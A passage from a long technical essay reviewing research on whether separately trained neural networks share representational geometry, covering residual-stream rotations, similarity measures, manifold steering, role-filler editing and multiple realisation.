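the square root of the summed squared differences. This is known as the Procrustes problem, and a standard matrix calculation solves it exactly. After the rotation, the same autoencoder worked on the other network.

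| | Toy, shared input and output weights | Toy, independent | Pythia-70m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance before rotation | Negative at every internal site | −1.53 to −0.58 | −2.11 to 0.75 |
| Explained variance after rotation | 0.976 to 0.990 | 0.965 to 0.987 | 0.85 to 0.99 |
| Size of the rotation, ‖R − I‖ | 9.4 to 10.7 | 10.80 to 11.25 | 31.99 on average |
| Expected size of a random rotation | 11.31 | 11.31 | 32.00 |

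According to the abstract, the rotation restores reconstruction to within 0.025 of the original level at every internal site, but this holds only for the toy networks. Even there, a high score is weak evidence that the same features respond to the same inputs. When McCann gave the autoencoder random noise with the same mean and covariance as the toy networks' activations, it still scored between 0.94 and 0.98. A high score therefore requires little more than vectors that vary by the right amounts in the right directions.

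McCann tested that separately by correlating how strongly each feature fired in the two networks on the same inputs. In Pythia, the rotation raised the average correlation from 0.01–0.08 to 0.25–0.44, depending on the layer. In the toy networks with shared weights, it raised the average from 0.03–0.51 to 0.27–0.74, while an autoencoder applied to its own network scored at least 0.96. The rotation therefore finds a real correspondence. But McCann's conclusion that it accounts for most of the difference between networks is too strong for Pythia, where even a correlation of 0.44 leaves about four fifths of the variation in a feature's firing unexplained.

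McCann also fitted a separate rotation at each site in the network, although the rotation theorem allows only one for the whole residual stream. Good fits at every site do not show that one network is a rotated copy of the other unless the rotations agree with each other.

Another of McCann's results is hard to reconcile with random rotations. Earlier studies compared autoencoders by their decoder directions and treated close matches as evidence that two networks had learned the same features. McCann reproduced such matches, with an average best cosine of 0.91 to 0.93 in the middle layers of Pythia, and concluded that the decoders match but the encoders need inputs in different coordinates. But if a rotation relates the features of two networks, it should rotate the decoder directions too. A random rotation in 512 dimensions leaves a vector almost perpendicular to its original direction,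 and the best match among 4,096 random directions would have a cosine of only about 0.16. The close matches may have arisen because the autoencoders started from the same random directions and many of these barely changed during training. Starting the autoencoders from different directions would test this.

Steering vectors, which researchers add to the stream to change a model's behaviour in a chosen way, give a more practical test. McCann built three on one toy network and added them, without rotating them, to the others that shared its input and output weights. A vector that shifts the reported nesting depth worked equally well in those networks. A vector that suppresses the "invalid" verdict needed about four times the strength. The third, which amplifies the signal for closing brackets, lowered accuracy in the other networks by 0.183 at a strength that had no effect in its own.

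On Pythia, vectors for sentiment, names and the size of numbers changed the predictions of other copies 1.8 to 10 times as much as they changed the original's. McCann calls this "inverted" transfer, and in a blog post on the paper, *Features of SAEs are universal*, says such vectors steer the opposite way. The Pythia measurements do not support that description, because they record only the size of the change in predictions, not its direction. McCann recommends rotating steering vectors before using them on another model, but the post presents the benefit as a prediction, not a result.

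### Whether the rotations are random

McCann claims that the fitted rotations look like uniform draws from all possible rotations, and in the blog post singles out this claim as the one most in need of scrutiny. The first piece of evidence is their size, which satisfies

‖R − I‖ = √(2d − 2·tr R),

where d is the width of the stream and tr R is the sum of R's diagonal entries. For a random rotation, tr R is close to 0 and the size is close to √(2d). Pythia's average of 31.99 fits this prediction. If ten directions had stayed the same in both models and the rest had turned at random, the size would have been about 31.7. In the toy networks with shared input and output weights, the smaller sizes correspond to a tr R between 7 and 20, as if that many of the 64 directions had stayed in place. This fits McCann's explanation that the shared weights hold some directions fixed.

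The second piece of evidence is the set of angles by which the rotation turns different planes in the space. A random rotation's angles spread evenly around the circle. McCann compared Pythia's angles with those of simulated random rotations and obtained p = 1.000, which means only that the test found no difference. A completely regular transformation would also pass. For example, a transformation that moves every coordinate one place along the list, and the last one to the front, has a size of exactly 32 and perfectly even angles.

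McCann rules out such reorderings by showing that even the nearest one is 29.6 away from the fitted rotation, about the same distance as for a random matrix. However, the same regular shift along some other set of axes would pass all three checks. The evidence therefore shows that the rotations are large and not close to a reordering, but it can't show that they are drawn uniformly at random.

The symmetry of plain gradient descent, which Kornblith and colleagues described, is a better reason to expect randomness. If the starting weights favour no direction, every rotated version of them was equally likely and would have led to a network rotated in the same way, so the rotation between two runs must be uniformly random. Both of McCann's designs were trained with Adam or its variant AdamW, which lack this symmetry, so the argument is only approximate for them.

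Two snapshots from the same training run differ less than two networks trained from different seeds. Between an early and a late version of one Pythia model, McCann found a rotation of size 16.81 at one layer, about half the size of the rotation between seeds. An autoencoder trained on one version scored −0.86 on the other without the rotation and 0.73 with it. These results come from a single pair of snapshots, and McCann warns against relying on them.

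### Aligning the weights themselves

If separately trained networks differed only in their coordinates, undoing that difference would make their weights identical. A less demanding test is whether a network with the average of their weights still works. Without alignment, even two copies of the same network can fail this test. If a copy of the XOR network from the first section has its two hidden units swapped, the weights into the first hidden unit are (1, −1) in the original and (−1, 1) in the copy, so they average to (0, 0). The same happens at the second unit, and the averaged network returns 0 for every input. Swapping the copy's units back before averaging gives the original network.

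Researchers measure how well two networks are aligned by the loss barrier between them. They move in a straight line from one set of weights to the other, compute the loss along the way, and record how far it rises above a straight line between the losses at the two ends. Networks with no barrier between them are called linearly mode connected. In *Git Re-Basin* (2023), Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa aligned networks by reordering their hidden units. According to *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, their method removed the barrier between image networks with a modified residual design, but reordering alone often leaves a barrier between transformers.

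The transformer paper therefore adds a rotation of the residual stream to the reordering of hidden units and attention heads. It compares several ways of choosing these changes. Activation matching pairs units that respond alike, and weight matching makes the weights as similar as possible. Learned matching starts from weight matching and adjusts the alignment to lower the loss of networks near the midpoint. The table gives the barriers for image transformers on the 10-class and 100-class photograph datasets that Lu and colleagues also used, and for small GPT-2-type language models.

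| Alignment | Images, 10 classes | Images, 100 classes | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
| Activation matching | 1.27 | 2.11 | 4.04 |
| Weight matching | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
| Learned matching, reordering only | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
| Learned matching with rotation | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

Learned matching uses the task's own loss, so it partly selects for a low barrier. But it cannot retrain the second network, because reordering and rotation leave that network's function unchanged. The zero barriers for the image models therefore show that two separately trained networks can lie in the same valley of the loss surface once one of them is suitably reordered and rotated. Weight matching, which uses no data, found most of this alignment. Learned matching left its pairing of units and heads essentially unchanged and mainly adjusted the rotation, mostly by less than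 45 degrees.

Two networks can have no barrier between them after alignment and still have different weights. McCann compared the aligned weights entry by entry in the toy networks with shared input and output weights, after searching over reorderings, rotations and rescalings. In the matrix that matched worst, the average squared difference was between 0.49 and 0.58. A more thorough search for the rotation reduced it to between 0.26 and 0.30, still at least 260 times the limit of 0.001 that McCann had set in advance. The networks' components also differed in importance. When McCann removed each of ten components in turn, the effects in one network correlated with those in another at only 0.52 to 0.69.

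Activations can match up to rotation even when the weights do not. McCann's explanation is that each component can produce the same outputs from the same inputs with many different weights. For example, if the second coordinate of the stream is 0 on every input of the task, the readers (2, 1) and (2, 5) always return the same number, but no rotation turns one into the other because their lengths differ. Unused parts add to the mismatch in weights. Two attention heads in the toy network had large weights but almost no effect on the output, so nothing in training made them alike in different runs.

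McCann goes further, claiming that the rotation that best aligns the weights and the one that best aligns the activations lie in disconnected regions, with no compromise between them. The evidence is a search that minimises (1 − λ) times the weight mismatch plus λ times the activation mismatch, for values of λ up to 100. For any λ above 0, the search ended with both mismatches worse than at λ = 0. But at λ = 1 only the activation mismatch counts, and the Procrustes calculation can find its minimum directly, so a search that ends with a worse activation mismatch than at λ = 0 has failed to find the minimum. Above 1, the formula rewards weight mismatch. The remaining difference between the weights is real, but this search does not establish why it remains.

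These results are evidence against a simple form of the geometric view, in which separately trained networks are the same network in different coordinates. The geometry of the networks' representations is partly similar, but the geometry of their weights is much less so.

### Networks of different designs

Networks with different designs and training data are a harder test. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025), Jha, Zhang, Shmatikov and Morris studied text-embedding models, which turn a whole passage into one vector. They trained a translator from one model's vectors to another's without showing it two vectors for the same passage. The translator had to produce vectors that looked typical of the second model, returned to the original when translated back, and preserved the relations among passages. For the best pairs of models, the translated vectors had a cosine similarity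 of 0.92 to the correct ones and could be used to match more than 8,000 shuffled passages without error.

This goes beyond what Laakso and Cottrell did, because the translator had no list of shared inputs showing which points belonged together. The overall shape of the two sets of vectors had to contain enough information to match them. The translator was a nonlinear network, so its success does not show that a rotation relates the models. Text-embedding models also learn from overlapping text with similar objectives.

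In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that as models become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even when one model learns from images and another from text. They found that the more capable a language model was, the more closely the similarities between its representations of different items matched those in vision models.

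Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that model size inflates some of these scores. CKA, the inner-product measure from the previous section, is far from 0 even for unrelated representations if they have many coordinates and the test uses few inputs. With 1,024 inputs and 4,096 independent random coordinates per model, CKA is about 0.8. Neighbour overlap, the share of an item's ten nearest neighbours that two models have in common, would be only about 0.01. Depth also inflates scores, because researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper models have more pairs to choose from.

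To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues took 204 pairs of vision and language models and shuffled the captions of 1,024 images so that they no longer matched the images. They recomputed the best score for many such shuffles and counted only the part of the real score that exceeded nearly all the shuffled scores. The correlation between a language model's capability and its similarity to vision models then fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for CKA, and from 0.89 to 0.39 for a measure based on the best-fitting rotation. For neighbour overlap, it stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models converge on which items are close together, but not on the distances between them.

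The correction is in dispute. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) show that correcting the best score over many layers can itself make a trend disappear, so whether the whole geometry converges remains open. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) states that the link between performance and similarity had appeared only for neighbour overlap, which conflicts with the uncorrected 0.86 that Gröger and colleagues report for CKA.

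*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that neighbour overlap and CKA differ in two ways: neighbour overlap is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and uses numerical similarities. The paper therefore adds a global measure that ignores exact distances. For each model, it finds the shortest network of links that connects all the items, then counts the links that two models share. After the same correction, this overlap also generally rose with capability, so agreement on which items belong together extends beyond close neighbours.

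You and colleagues then gave less credit for a shared link when the two models disagreed about its length, and the trend flattened as they made the penalty stricter. The penalty multiplies each link's credit by

exp(−|log(a/b)|/τ),

where a and b are its lengths in the two models, each measured relative to the typical large distance in that model. At τ = 1, a link twice as long in one model as in the other still earns half the credit. At τ = 0.01, a difference of just 1% reduces the credit to 0.37, and at τ = 0.0001 the same difference leaves essentially nothing. Failure at the strictest setting says little, because hardly any two measurements agree so closely. The results show that the distances are not equal, which is compatible with their being roughly similar.

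The best-supported agreement between networks of different designs is thus about which items are near which. Rotations preserve much more than this, including the distances and angles that Premise 3 concerns, so this evidence supports only a weaker form of the premise.

### Why hard tasks might force agreement

*Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) gives a mathematical account of why separately trained networks should agree. On this account, a harder task has fewer solutions, so any two are more likely to be alike. Yamins and Nayebi measure a task's difficulty for a layer by the smallest number of nonlinear units the layer needs to solve it. Their comparison allows any linear map with a shift, provided that it merges no two points, which is looser than allowing only rotations.

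Their first theorem shows that if such linear maps relate two networks' representations at two neighbouring layers, the individual units must match too, up to order and scale. This is because a ReLU unit bends the network's output where the unit's input crosses zero. A linear map can stretch or tilt the output, but it cannot remove the bend or move it to other inputs. If the outputs of the two layers correspond, each bend in one network must have a bend at the same inputs in the other, so each unit that the task requires must have a partner. If the task requires at least 60 of a layer's 100 units, at least 60 of them must match.

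The second theorem requires a match only at the last layer and extends it backwards, one layer at a time. It assumes that the networks are minimal (roughly, that no unit in a layer duplicates the work of others). It also excludes exact coincidences among the weights, such as the three-unit ReLU identity described earlier. Random weights would almost never have such coincidences, but trained weights are not random, and Yamins and Nayebi leave open whether training makes the coincidences more likely. They also leave open how close real networks are to minimal, though the unused heads in McCann's toy network suggest that some are not minimal.

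For transformers, they find that individual units match inside the feed-forward and attention layers, but the coordinates of the residual stream do not, and only the linear correspondence holds there. This agrees with the rotation theorem and with McCann's fits. It also partly answers Fodor and Lepore, since under these assumptions two networks do share axes, which are determined by the task.

The theory does not predict equal distances, however. Suppose a layer represents two inputs as (1, 0) and (0, 1). Duplicating the first unit and halving the outgoing weights of both copies leaves the function unchanged, but the representations become (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and the distance between them grows from 1.41 to 1.73. Yamins and Nayebi conclude that comparing raw distances can make equivalent networks look different, and they propose removing such redundancy first. They also cite Huang and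 colleagues, who studied recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step. On harder tasks, separately trained networks became more similar in how their activity developed over time, while their weights became more different.

### Agreement without use

Two networks can also have similar geometries for reasons unrelated to how they use their representations. A layer with many random linear units roughly preserves the distances among its inputs. Two untrained layers of this kind have similar geometries because each resembles the geometry of the data. If training leaves part of this geometry in place, the networks will still share it, even if their later layers don't use it.

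*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports an average similarity score (CKA) of 0.864 between language models with random weights and only 0.612 between trained ones. It attributes much of the similarity between trained models to their shared architecture and to the statistics of language. The comparison does not show that this similarity is left over from before training, because trained models may be similar in different ways from untrained ones. But a high similarity score is not evidence of learning unless it is compared with the score for untrained models.

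The paper also found the strongest agreement on problems where the models' reasoning failed, and in the layers that process the input before the models produce an answer. Networks that share a geometry may therefore still use it differently. Even a geometry that appears only after training may be a by-product of the common data and objective. To find out whether a network relies on it, researchers have to alter the geometry and see whether the output changes.

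## Whether reshaping representations changes behaviour

To test whether a network uses the geometry of its representations, researchers overwrite an activation partway through the computation and observe how the output changes. The weights stay fixed, so "behaviour" here excludes the effects of rounding the weights or training further. It means only the network's outputs, including those for activations that no ordinary input would produce.

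The simplest such intervention is to add a steering vector s to the activation h:

h′ = h + αs,

where α sets the strength. Researchers often take s to be the difference between two averages. To steer a model from "Monday" to "Thursday", they average its activations over questions with the answer Monday, do the same for Thursday, and subtract the first average from the second. As α rises from 0 to 1, the activation moves in a straight line from one average towards the other.

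The averages for Tuesday and Wednesday may lie far from that line. Researchers can instead fit a smooth curve through the averages for all seven days and move the activation along it. This method is called manifold steering because mathematicians call smooth curves and surfaces manifolds.

### A car on a hill

Goodfire introduced the idea with a small model of "mountain car", a standard simulation in which a car must gain momentum to climb out of a valley. The model receives an image of the scene and an action, and predicts the next image. Its encoder turns each image into a vector of 64 numbers. Images with the car in neighbouring positions mostly produced neighbouring vectors, which together formed a curve.

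In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) moved the encoder's vector in 20 steps between two positions of the car. Along the curve, the predicted images showed the car moving smoothly up the hill. Along the straight line, the car became blurred or ambiguous and then jumped to its destination. Goodfire adds that some straight lines cross another part of the string, where the car briefly appears in an unrelated place.

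The paper also reports that distances along the string correlate at 0.99 with distances between the model's "outputs", while straight-line distances correlate at only 0.06. The researchers calculated these outputs from how close each of the encoder's vectors lay to the average vector for each position, not from the predicted images. The correlation therefore compares the encoder's geometry with itself, and only the images are evidence about behaviour.

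### The circle of weekdays

The experiments on language models use the models' actual output probabilities. Wurgaft and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. At layer 28 of 32, the average activations for the seven answers formed a loop in calendar order. The output probabilities also formed a loop, because when the model answers "Friday", most of the remaining probability is on Thursday and Saturday.

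For every pair of days, the researchers replaced the activation with 50 successive points along the curve and along the straight line between them, and averaged the outputs over 16 prompts. Steering along the curve moved the probability from one day to the next in order, while steering in a straight line made it jump between days that are not neighbours. Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks* reports that steering in a straight line also made the model predict words that are not weekdays.

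A simple example shows how such words can outscore the days. Suppose the seven days lie at equal intervals on a circle of radius 1, each day's score is the inner product of the activation with that day's position, and some other word has a fixed score of 0.5. Halfway along the curve from Monday to Thursday, Tuesday and Wednesday score 0.90 each. Halfway along the straight line, the activation is only 0.22 from the centre, so they score 0.20 each, below the other word. This example doesn't explain the jumps between days, because Tuesday and Wednesday still score higher than the other days.

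To measure how natural the steered outputs were, Wurgaft and colleagues computed their distance from the nearest point on the curve of ordinary outputs. For two lists of probabilities p and q, this distance is

−log Σ √(pᵢqᵢ),

which is 0 when the lists are identical and grows as they overlap less. The researchers also ran the experiment backwards. They chose a path along the output curve, searched for activations that would produce it, and checked how closely these followed the activation curve. A score of 1 would be a perfect match. They repeated both tests with months, letters and ages.

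| Task | Departure from ordinary outputs, curve | Departure, straight line | Backward test, path found from outputs | Backward test, straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

On average, straight-line steering departed from ordinary outputs about 2.8 times as far as curved steering did. The ratios are safer to rely on than the absolute values, which may be sums over many points. The paper's formula averages the distance along the path, but an average of 5.21 would mean that even curved steering gave outputs with almost nothing in common with ordinary ones. That does not fit the smooth paths in the paper's plots.

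Part of the curve's advantage comes from the experiment's design. The curve passes through the averages of real activations, so at those points the intervention inserts something close to what the model would have computed anyway. The backward test avoids this problem because it starts from the outputs, but it searched only 32 directions, all chosen because ordinary activations vary strongly along them. It could not have found an equally good path outside those directions.

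Wurgaft and colleagues also found that distances along the two curves are strongly correlated, at 0.99 for weekdays, 0.89 for months and 0.999 for letters and ages. They interpret this as a near match between the geometry of activations and that of outputs. But the correlations would also be high if both curves merely had the items in the same order at roughly even intervals. Distances along each curve would then be roughly proportional to the number of steps between items, whatever the curves' shapes.

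A further experiment shows that such structure doesn't always reflect the training text. The researchers assigned arbitrary words to the squares of a 5 × 5 grid and gave the model a sequence of words generated by wandering from square to square. The model's activations came to form a bent sheet with the layout of the grid. Moving the activations along one direction of the sheet changed the predicted horizontal position but barely changed the vertical one, while moving them along the other direction changed the vertical position and barely changed the horizontal one.

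In all these language tasks, the concept represented on the curve is also the model's answer. Wurgaft and colleagues have not tested concepts such as refusal or flattery, which affect whole passages, or quantities that a model computes on the way to an answer. Later work on such intermediate quantities, listed in Goodfire's *The Neural Geometry Series* (2026), examines a component of the same Llama model that adds numbers by manipulating circular representations of them.

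### A language model's estimate of a distribution

In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), also at Goodfire, steered a quantity that Llama-3.2-1B has to infer. They gave the model long lists of whole numbers drawn at random from a bell curve. After about 100 numbers, its probabilities for the next number closely matched the bell curve, so the researchers could read its estimates of the mean and spread (standard deviation) from its outputs. When they varied the mean from 300 to 700 with the spread fixed at 100, the model's activations traced a curve. Varying the spread gave a second curve.

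The researchers then tried to move the estimated mean from 300 to 500 without changing the estimated spread. Going halfway along the straight line towards the average activation for 700 moved the mean but also made the spread much too large. Moving along the curve changed the mean and largely preserved the spread.

In another experiment, however, the model produced an unusually wide spread without steering when the numbers switched from a mean of 300 to a mean of 700 partway through the list. Its mean adjusted quickly, but its spread took about 300 tokens to recover. Since the model can produce a wide distribution between the two means by itself when the evidence changes, straight-line steering fails here because it changes more than the mean, which is a narrower failure than producing outputs the model would never give.

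Sarfati and colleagues also distinguish where activations lie from how information can be read from them. They trained linear classifiers, called probes, to recognise the mean from the activations. At the last layer, the probes were right 99% of the time. But a probe that separated two neighbouring means worked only for other means close by, because the useful direction changed along the curve. Steering along a single probe direction disturbed the spread, while following the gradual change in probe directions preserved it for means between about 300 and 500. So even when a probe reads a quantity almost perfectly, steering along its direction may not change that quantity without affecting other properties.

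### Exchanging words and their roles

A list of the words in a sentence does not determine its meaning. "Cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" contain the same words, so a network that simply added up one vector per word would represent them identically. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, test one way in which a network could keep them apart. Each element, or filler, has a vector f, and each position, or role, has a vector r. The network combines them as

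E = W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b,

where f ⊗ r is the table of all products of an entry of f with an entry of r, W is a matrix that turns the summed tables into a vector, and b is a constant.

Suppose "cats" is (1, 2), "dogs" is (3, 1), the subject role is (1, 0) and the object role is (0, 1). If we leave out the verb, "cats chase dogs" becomes the table [[1, 3], [2, 1]], and "dogs chase cats" becomes [[3, 1], [1, 2]]. Adding only the word vectors would give (4, 3) for both sentences.

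Their method, DISCOVER, learns the vectors, W and b that best reproduce a trained network's representations. It then replaces the originals with these reconstructions and checks the network's outputs. The outputs changed little, if at all, in small networks of several designs and in seven large language models. The formula also worked for new combinations. After the researchers fitted it to sentences in which "scientist" was never the subject, it worked for sentences in which "scientist" was the subject.

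The formula also specifies how to edit a representation. To move "clever" from the subject to the object, one adds W(f ⊗ (r₂ − r₁)), where f stands for "clever", r₁ for the subject's adjective and r₂ for the object's adjective. After this edit, a model given "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" behaved as if its input had been "the doctor helped the clever lawyer".

Techno-Science reports an experiment in which the language model GPT-OSS read −2 + 3 × −4, which equals −14. When the researchers replaced its representation of 3 with that of 8, it answered −34, the correct result for −2 + 8 × −4. Across 31 kinds of edit in arithmetic, logic, programming and language, the answer changed as intended in 90.3% of cases on average. This is strong evidence that the later layers use the structure, because an edit has to produce a particular new answer, not just change the old one. The average does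 not show how much success varied among the 31 kinds.

McCoy and colleagues include W so that stretching or rotating the space makes no difference to their hypothesis, and they note that a network can easily undo such changes. DISCOVER therefore supports a shared system for combining fillers with roles, but that system could exist in many geometries with different distances and angles.

### Small features with equal effects

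The size of a feature in a representation can be a poor guide to its effect on the output. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue this in *Representation biases*, using experiments that three of them published in 2024. They trained a network to report two independent properties of its input. The easy property was a linear function of the input, and the hard one was highly nonlinear. The network learned both perfectly, including on new inputs, but in the layer just before the output, the easy property explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one only about 5%.

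The readout weights compensate for differences in scale between properties. Suppose a layer stores an easy property as 3 or −3 in its first coordinate and a hard one as 1 or −1 in its second. The easy property accounts for 90% of the variance, and changing it moves the representation by 6, compared with 2 for the hard one. Yet readout weights of (1/3, 0) and (0, 1) return 1 or −1 for both, so each property fully determines its own output.

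This distorted comparisons between networks. A network that computed both properties looked very similar to one that computed only the easy property, and very different from one that computed only the hard property. Networks trained on the same hard properties were less similar to each other than to networks trained on easy ones. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that separately trained systems may have similar representations partly because they share easy features.

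They trace the imbalance to two causes. Networks tend to learn easy features first, and training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap. Hard features also allow several solutions that no linear transformation can turn into one another, so their variance spreads over more directions.

The imbalance still affects interventions. In the example, a push must exceed 3 to reverse the easy property but only 1 to reverse the hard one. Lampinen and colleagues accept that size matters here, but they object to treating variance as a measure of importance. Their objection applies to how researchers choose what to intervene on, which is often by principal component analysis, a method that favours large features. A successful intervention on such a feature confirms that it matters but doesn't rule out that others matter too. A strong push on one feature can also mask the contribution of another.

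Braun and colleagues went further in separating geometry from outputs. They let the weights of two-layer linear networks drift at random among values that solve a task perfectly. A linear decoder fitted to the initial hidden layer soon failed, but the network's own outputs remained correct because its second layer changed along with its first. Even when two such networks computed the same function, the correlation between their tables of inner products fluctuated unpredictably unless both had the smallest possible weights, which fix the table. Similar geometry therefore reliably indicated similar function only under an extra constraint on the weights.

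### The same skull from two networks

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes a pixel's position and distance from the centre and returns its colour, so running the network on every pixel draws the picture. Plotting a hidden neuron's activation at every pixel also produces a picture, and the researchers used these pictures to see how each network builds up the skull.

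The first network, which draws a skull, came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing which ones to vary further. An evolutionary algorithm changed the network's weights and added neurons. The researchers rewrote this network in ordinary layers, then trained a second network with the same architecture, starting from random weights, to draw the same skull by gradient descent. The two networks' pictures looked identical.

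The networks were very different inside. In the evolved network, left–right symmetry appeared in the early layers and persisted, and separate neurons corresponded to features such as the eyes and mouth. The trained network was a patchwork that became symmetric only at the output. Changing single weights in the evolved network could open the mouth or make one eye wink, whereas changing weights in the trained network distorted the skull in no recognisable pattern. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's kind of representation fractured, because it splits one regularity into several disconnected pieces, and entangled, because changing one feature disturbs others.

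Kumar and colleagues think the trained network is unlikely to contain the same orderly features along other axes, where a rotation would reveal them, because its neurons contain many fine patterns that look nothing like a skull. The disorder also remained when they plotted the network's activations along principal components and when they changed its weights in random directions, a test that favours no particular axes.

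The comparison has limits. The networks agree on a grid of pixels but may compute different functions between those pixels. The researchers chose which examples of weight changes to print, though they published all of them, and they judged order and disorder by eye. The first network came from Picbreeder, where visitors kept choosing among random variations of existing pictures. Earlier research found that this favoured networks whose variations were useful, so the network's orderly response to changed weights may be a result of that selection and not something to expect from every network that draws a skull well.

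### What an intervention can establish

The steering and editing experiments show that the shared geometry affects behaviour in these networks. Later layers respond to position along the weekday curve, to the estimated mean and to the role of a word. Other networks might still compute the same function with a different geometry.

The number task provides a counterexample. With the spread fixed at 100, the logarithm of the probability of a number n, for an estimated mean μ, is

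μn/10,000 − n²/20,000,

plus an amount that is the same for every n and that softmax ignores. Consider a network without a final normalisation that represents its estimate as (μ, 1) and whose head has the row (n/10,000, −n²/20,000) for the number n. It produces exactly these scores, and its representations for different means lie on a straight line. Halfway between (300, 1) and (700, 1) is (500, 1), which gives a bell curve around 500 with the correct spread. Straight-line steering would work perfectly in this network. The curve that Sarfati and colleagues found is a fact about how Llama represents its estimate, and the task could have been solved without it.

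Steering experiments also provide limited evidence about distances and angles. As an earlier section showed, a linear reader can compensate for any invertible linear transformation of what it reads. Such a transformation keeps straight lines straight and curves curved, and each point on the new path produces the same output as the matching point on the old one. Curved steering would therefore outperform straight-line steering by the same margin in a network with quite different distances and angles. The comparison does test whether the activations for intermediate values lie on the line between the endpoints.

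Lampinen and colleagues use homomorphic encryption as an extreme example of how little structure a computation needs in its representations. This method lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. The encrypted representations have no readable structure, yet every intermediate result is correct once decrypted. The method is too slow for many purposes, and nobody suggests that trained networks work this way. Practical limits on learning and computing may push them towards simpler arrangements.

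### Whether shape predicts more than test results do

Defenders of geometry can accept that other shapes would have been possible. Their best reply is that outputs on a test set describe a network incompletely. Two networks that pass the same test may still differ on new inputs or when someone intervenes on them, and their internal shape may reveal this in advance. According to *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025), very many representations count as equivalent if a transformation between them need only preserve observed outputs. Fewer do if it must also preserve the effects of interventions, and fractured representations meet the first standard but not the second.

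The evidence on interventions is good, but only for a narrow range of tasks. Outputs alone are not enough to predict what an added vector will do, because a rotated copy of a network gives the same outputs but responds differently to the same vector. The fitted curves and the DISCOVER formula did predict the effects of many interventions, but they succeeded because the researchers could also observe how the later layers responded. As with the swapped "yes" and "no" rows earlier, swapping the head's rows for "Tuesday" and "Thursday" would leave the curve unchanged, but steering along it would produce the days in a different order.

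The claim about generalisation has much weaker support. A network's function includes its outputs on new inputs, so two networks with the same function generalise equally well whatever their geometry. Geometry can therefore help predict generalisation only when the whole function is not yet known, and Braun and colleagues proved that it need not help even then. Among two-layer linear networks that solve one task perfectly, those with the lowest error on a second, unseen dataset can still have almost any geometry in their hidden layer.

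In one of their experiments on handwritten digits, the researchers changed the weights of a ReLU network only in input directions that the training images never used. On those images, the outputs and hidden representations stayed the same. When the researchers added noise to the inputs, the altered network made more errors than the original. The weights contained the difference, but nobody could have predicted the extra errors from a test on the original images or from the geometry of their representations.

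Kumar and colleagues argue that fractured representations harm generalisation, creativity and later learning, but their skull experiment measures none of these on a new task. For language models, they cite inconsistent addition by GPT-3, a 2020 model, as a symptom. It correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials, but failed in all three with chickens, ducks and geese. Using separate mechanisms for the same sum could produce this pattern, but six answers cannot identify the mechanism, and nobody examined the model's internals in this test. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that such failures diminish in larger models, but maintain that the fractured representations may persist.

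The best evidence on this side is that DISCOVER extends to words in roles that its fitting data left out, so a description of structure learned from some inputs correctly predicted how a network would handle others. To test the reply directly, researchers could take several networks with equal test scores, predict from their geometry which will fail on a new kind of input, and compare those predictions with ones based on the weights or on additional outputs.

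## Whether individual weights still carry behaviour

Premise 2 of the rotation argument is that if every value can change while the behaviour stays the same, the particular values do not carry the behaviour. Whether this follows depends on what "carry" means. It could mean that a value is universally necessary, so that every network with the same function has it. It could mean that the value is locally necessary, so that changing only that value would change this network's function. Or it could mean that the value is meaningful alone, so that someone could work out its contribution without looking at the rest of the network.

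A network that doubles its input and then triples the result computes y = 3·(2x) = 6x. The weight 2 is not universally necessary, because the weights 1 and 6 give the same function. It is locally necessary, because changing it to 1 while keeping the 3 gives 3x. It is not meaningful alone, because someone who saw only the 2 could not tell that the network multiplies by 6.

Rotating a network disproves universal necessity but leaves the other two claims open. "Behaviour" still means the function, although most of the experiments test only a sample of it. Unless noted, this section excludes the effects of rounding all the weights or training them further.

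### One rhythm from many circuits

Philosophers call it multiple realisation when different physical states can underlie the same mental state, so that no one of them is necessary in every case. In 1967, Hilary Putnam argued that pain cannot be the same thing as one particular kind of brain state, because an octopus might feel pain with a very different nervous system. Jaegwon Kim later replied that this still allows narrower claims, such as that pain in humans is a particular state of the human brain. If that claim is true, the brain state is necessary for pain in humans, even though an octopus might feel pain without it.

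A biological case closer to neural networks is the small circuit of neurons that drives rhythmic stomach movements in lobsters and crabs. Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder (2004) simulated more than 20 million versions of it, with different synaptic strengths and cell properties. Hundreds of thousands of versions produced a rhythm like that of real animals, although the strength of a given synapse could differ widely among them. No particular synaptic strength is necessary for the rhythm, but changing one synapse in a working circuit can still disrupt it.

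These circuits are not rotated copies of one another, so they are better evidence than rotation that different mechanisms can do the same job. They are weaker evidence in another way, because they match only in their normal rhythm, whereas a rotated transformer matches the original on every input. When experimenters heated the circuits of real crabs, the rhythm broke down differently in different animals.

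Sometimes the weights of one network hold a relation that another network has in its architecture. Suppose a network looks for edges in a row of four pixels by subtracting each pixel from its right-hand neighbour. A fully connected layer does this with twelve weights:

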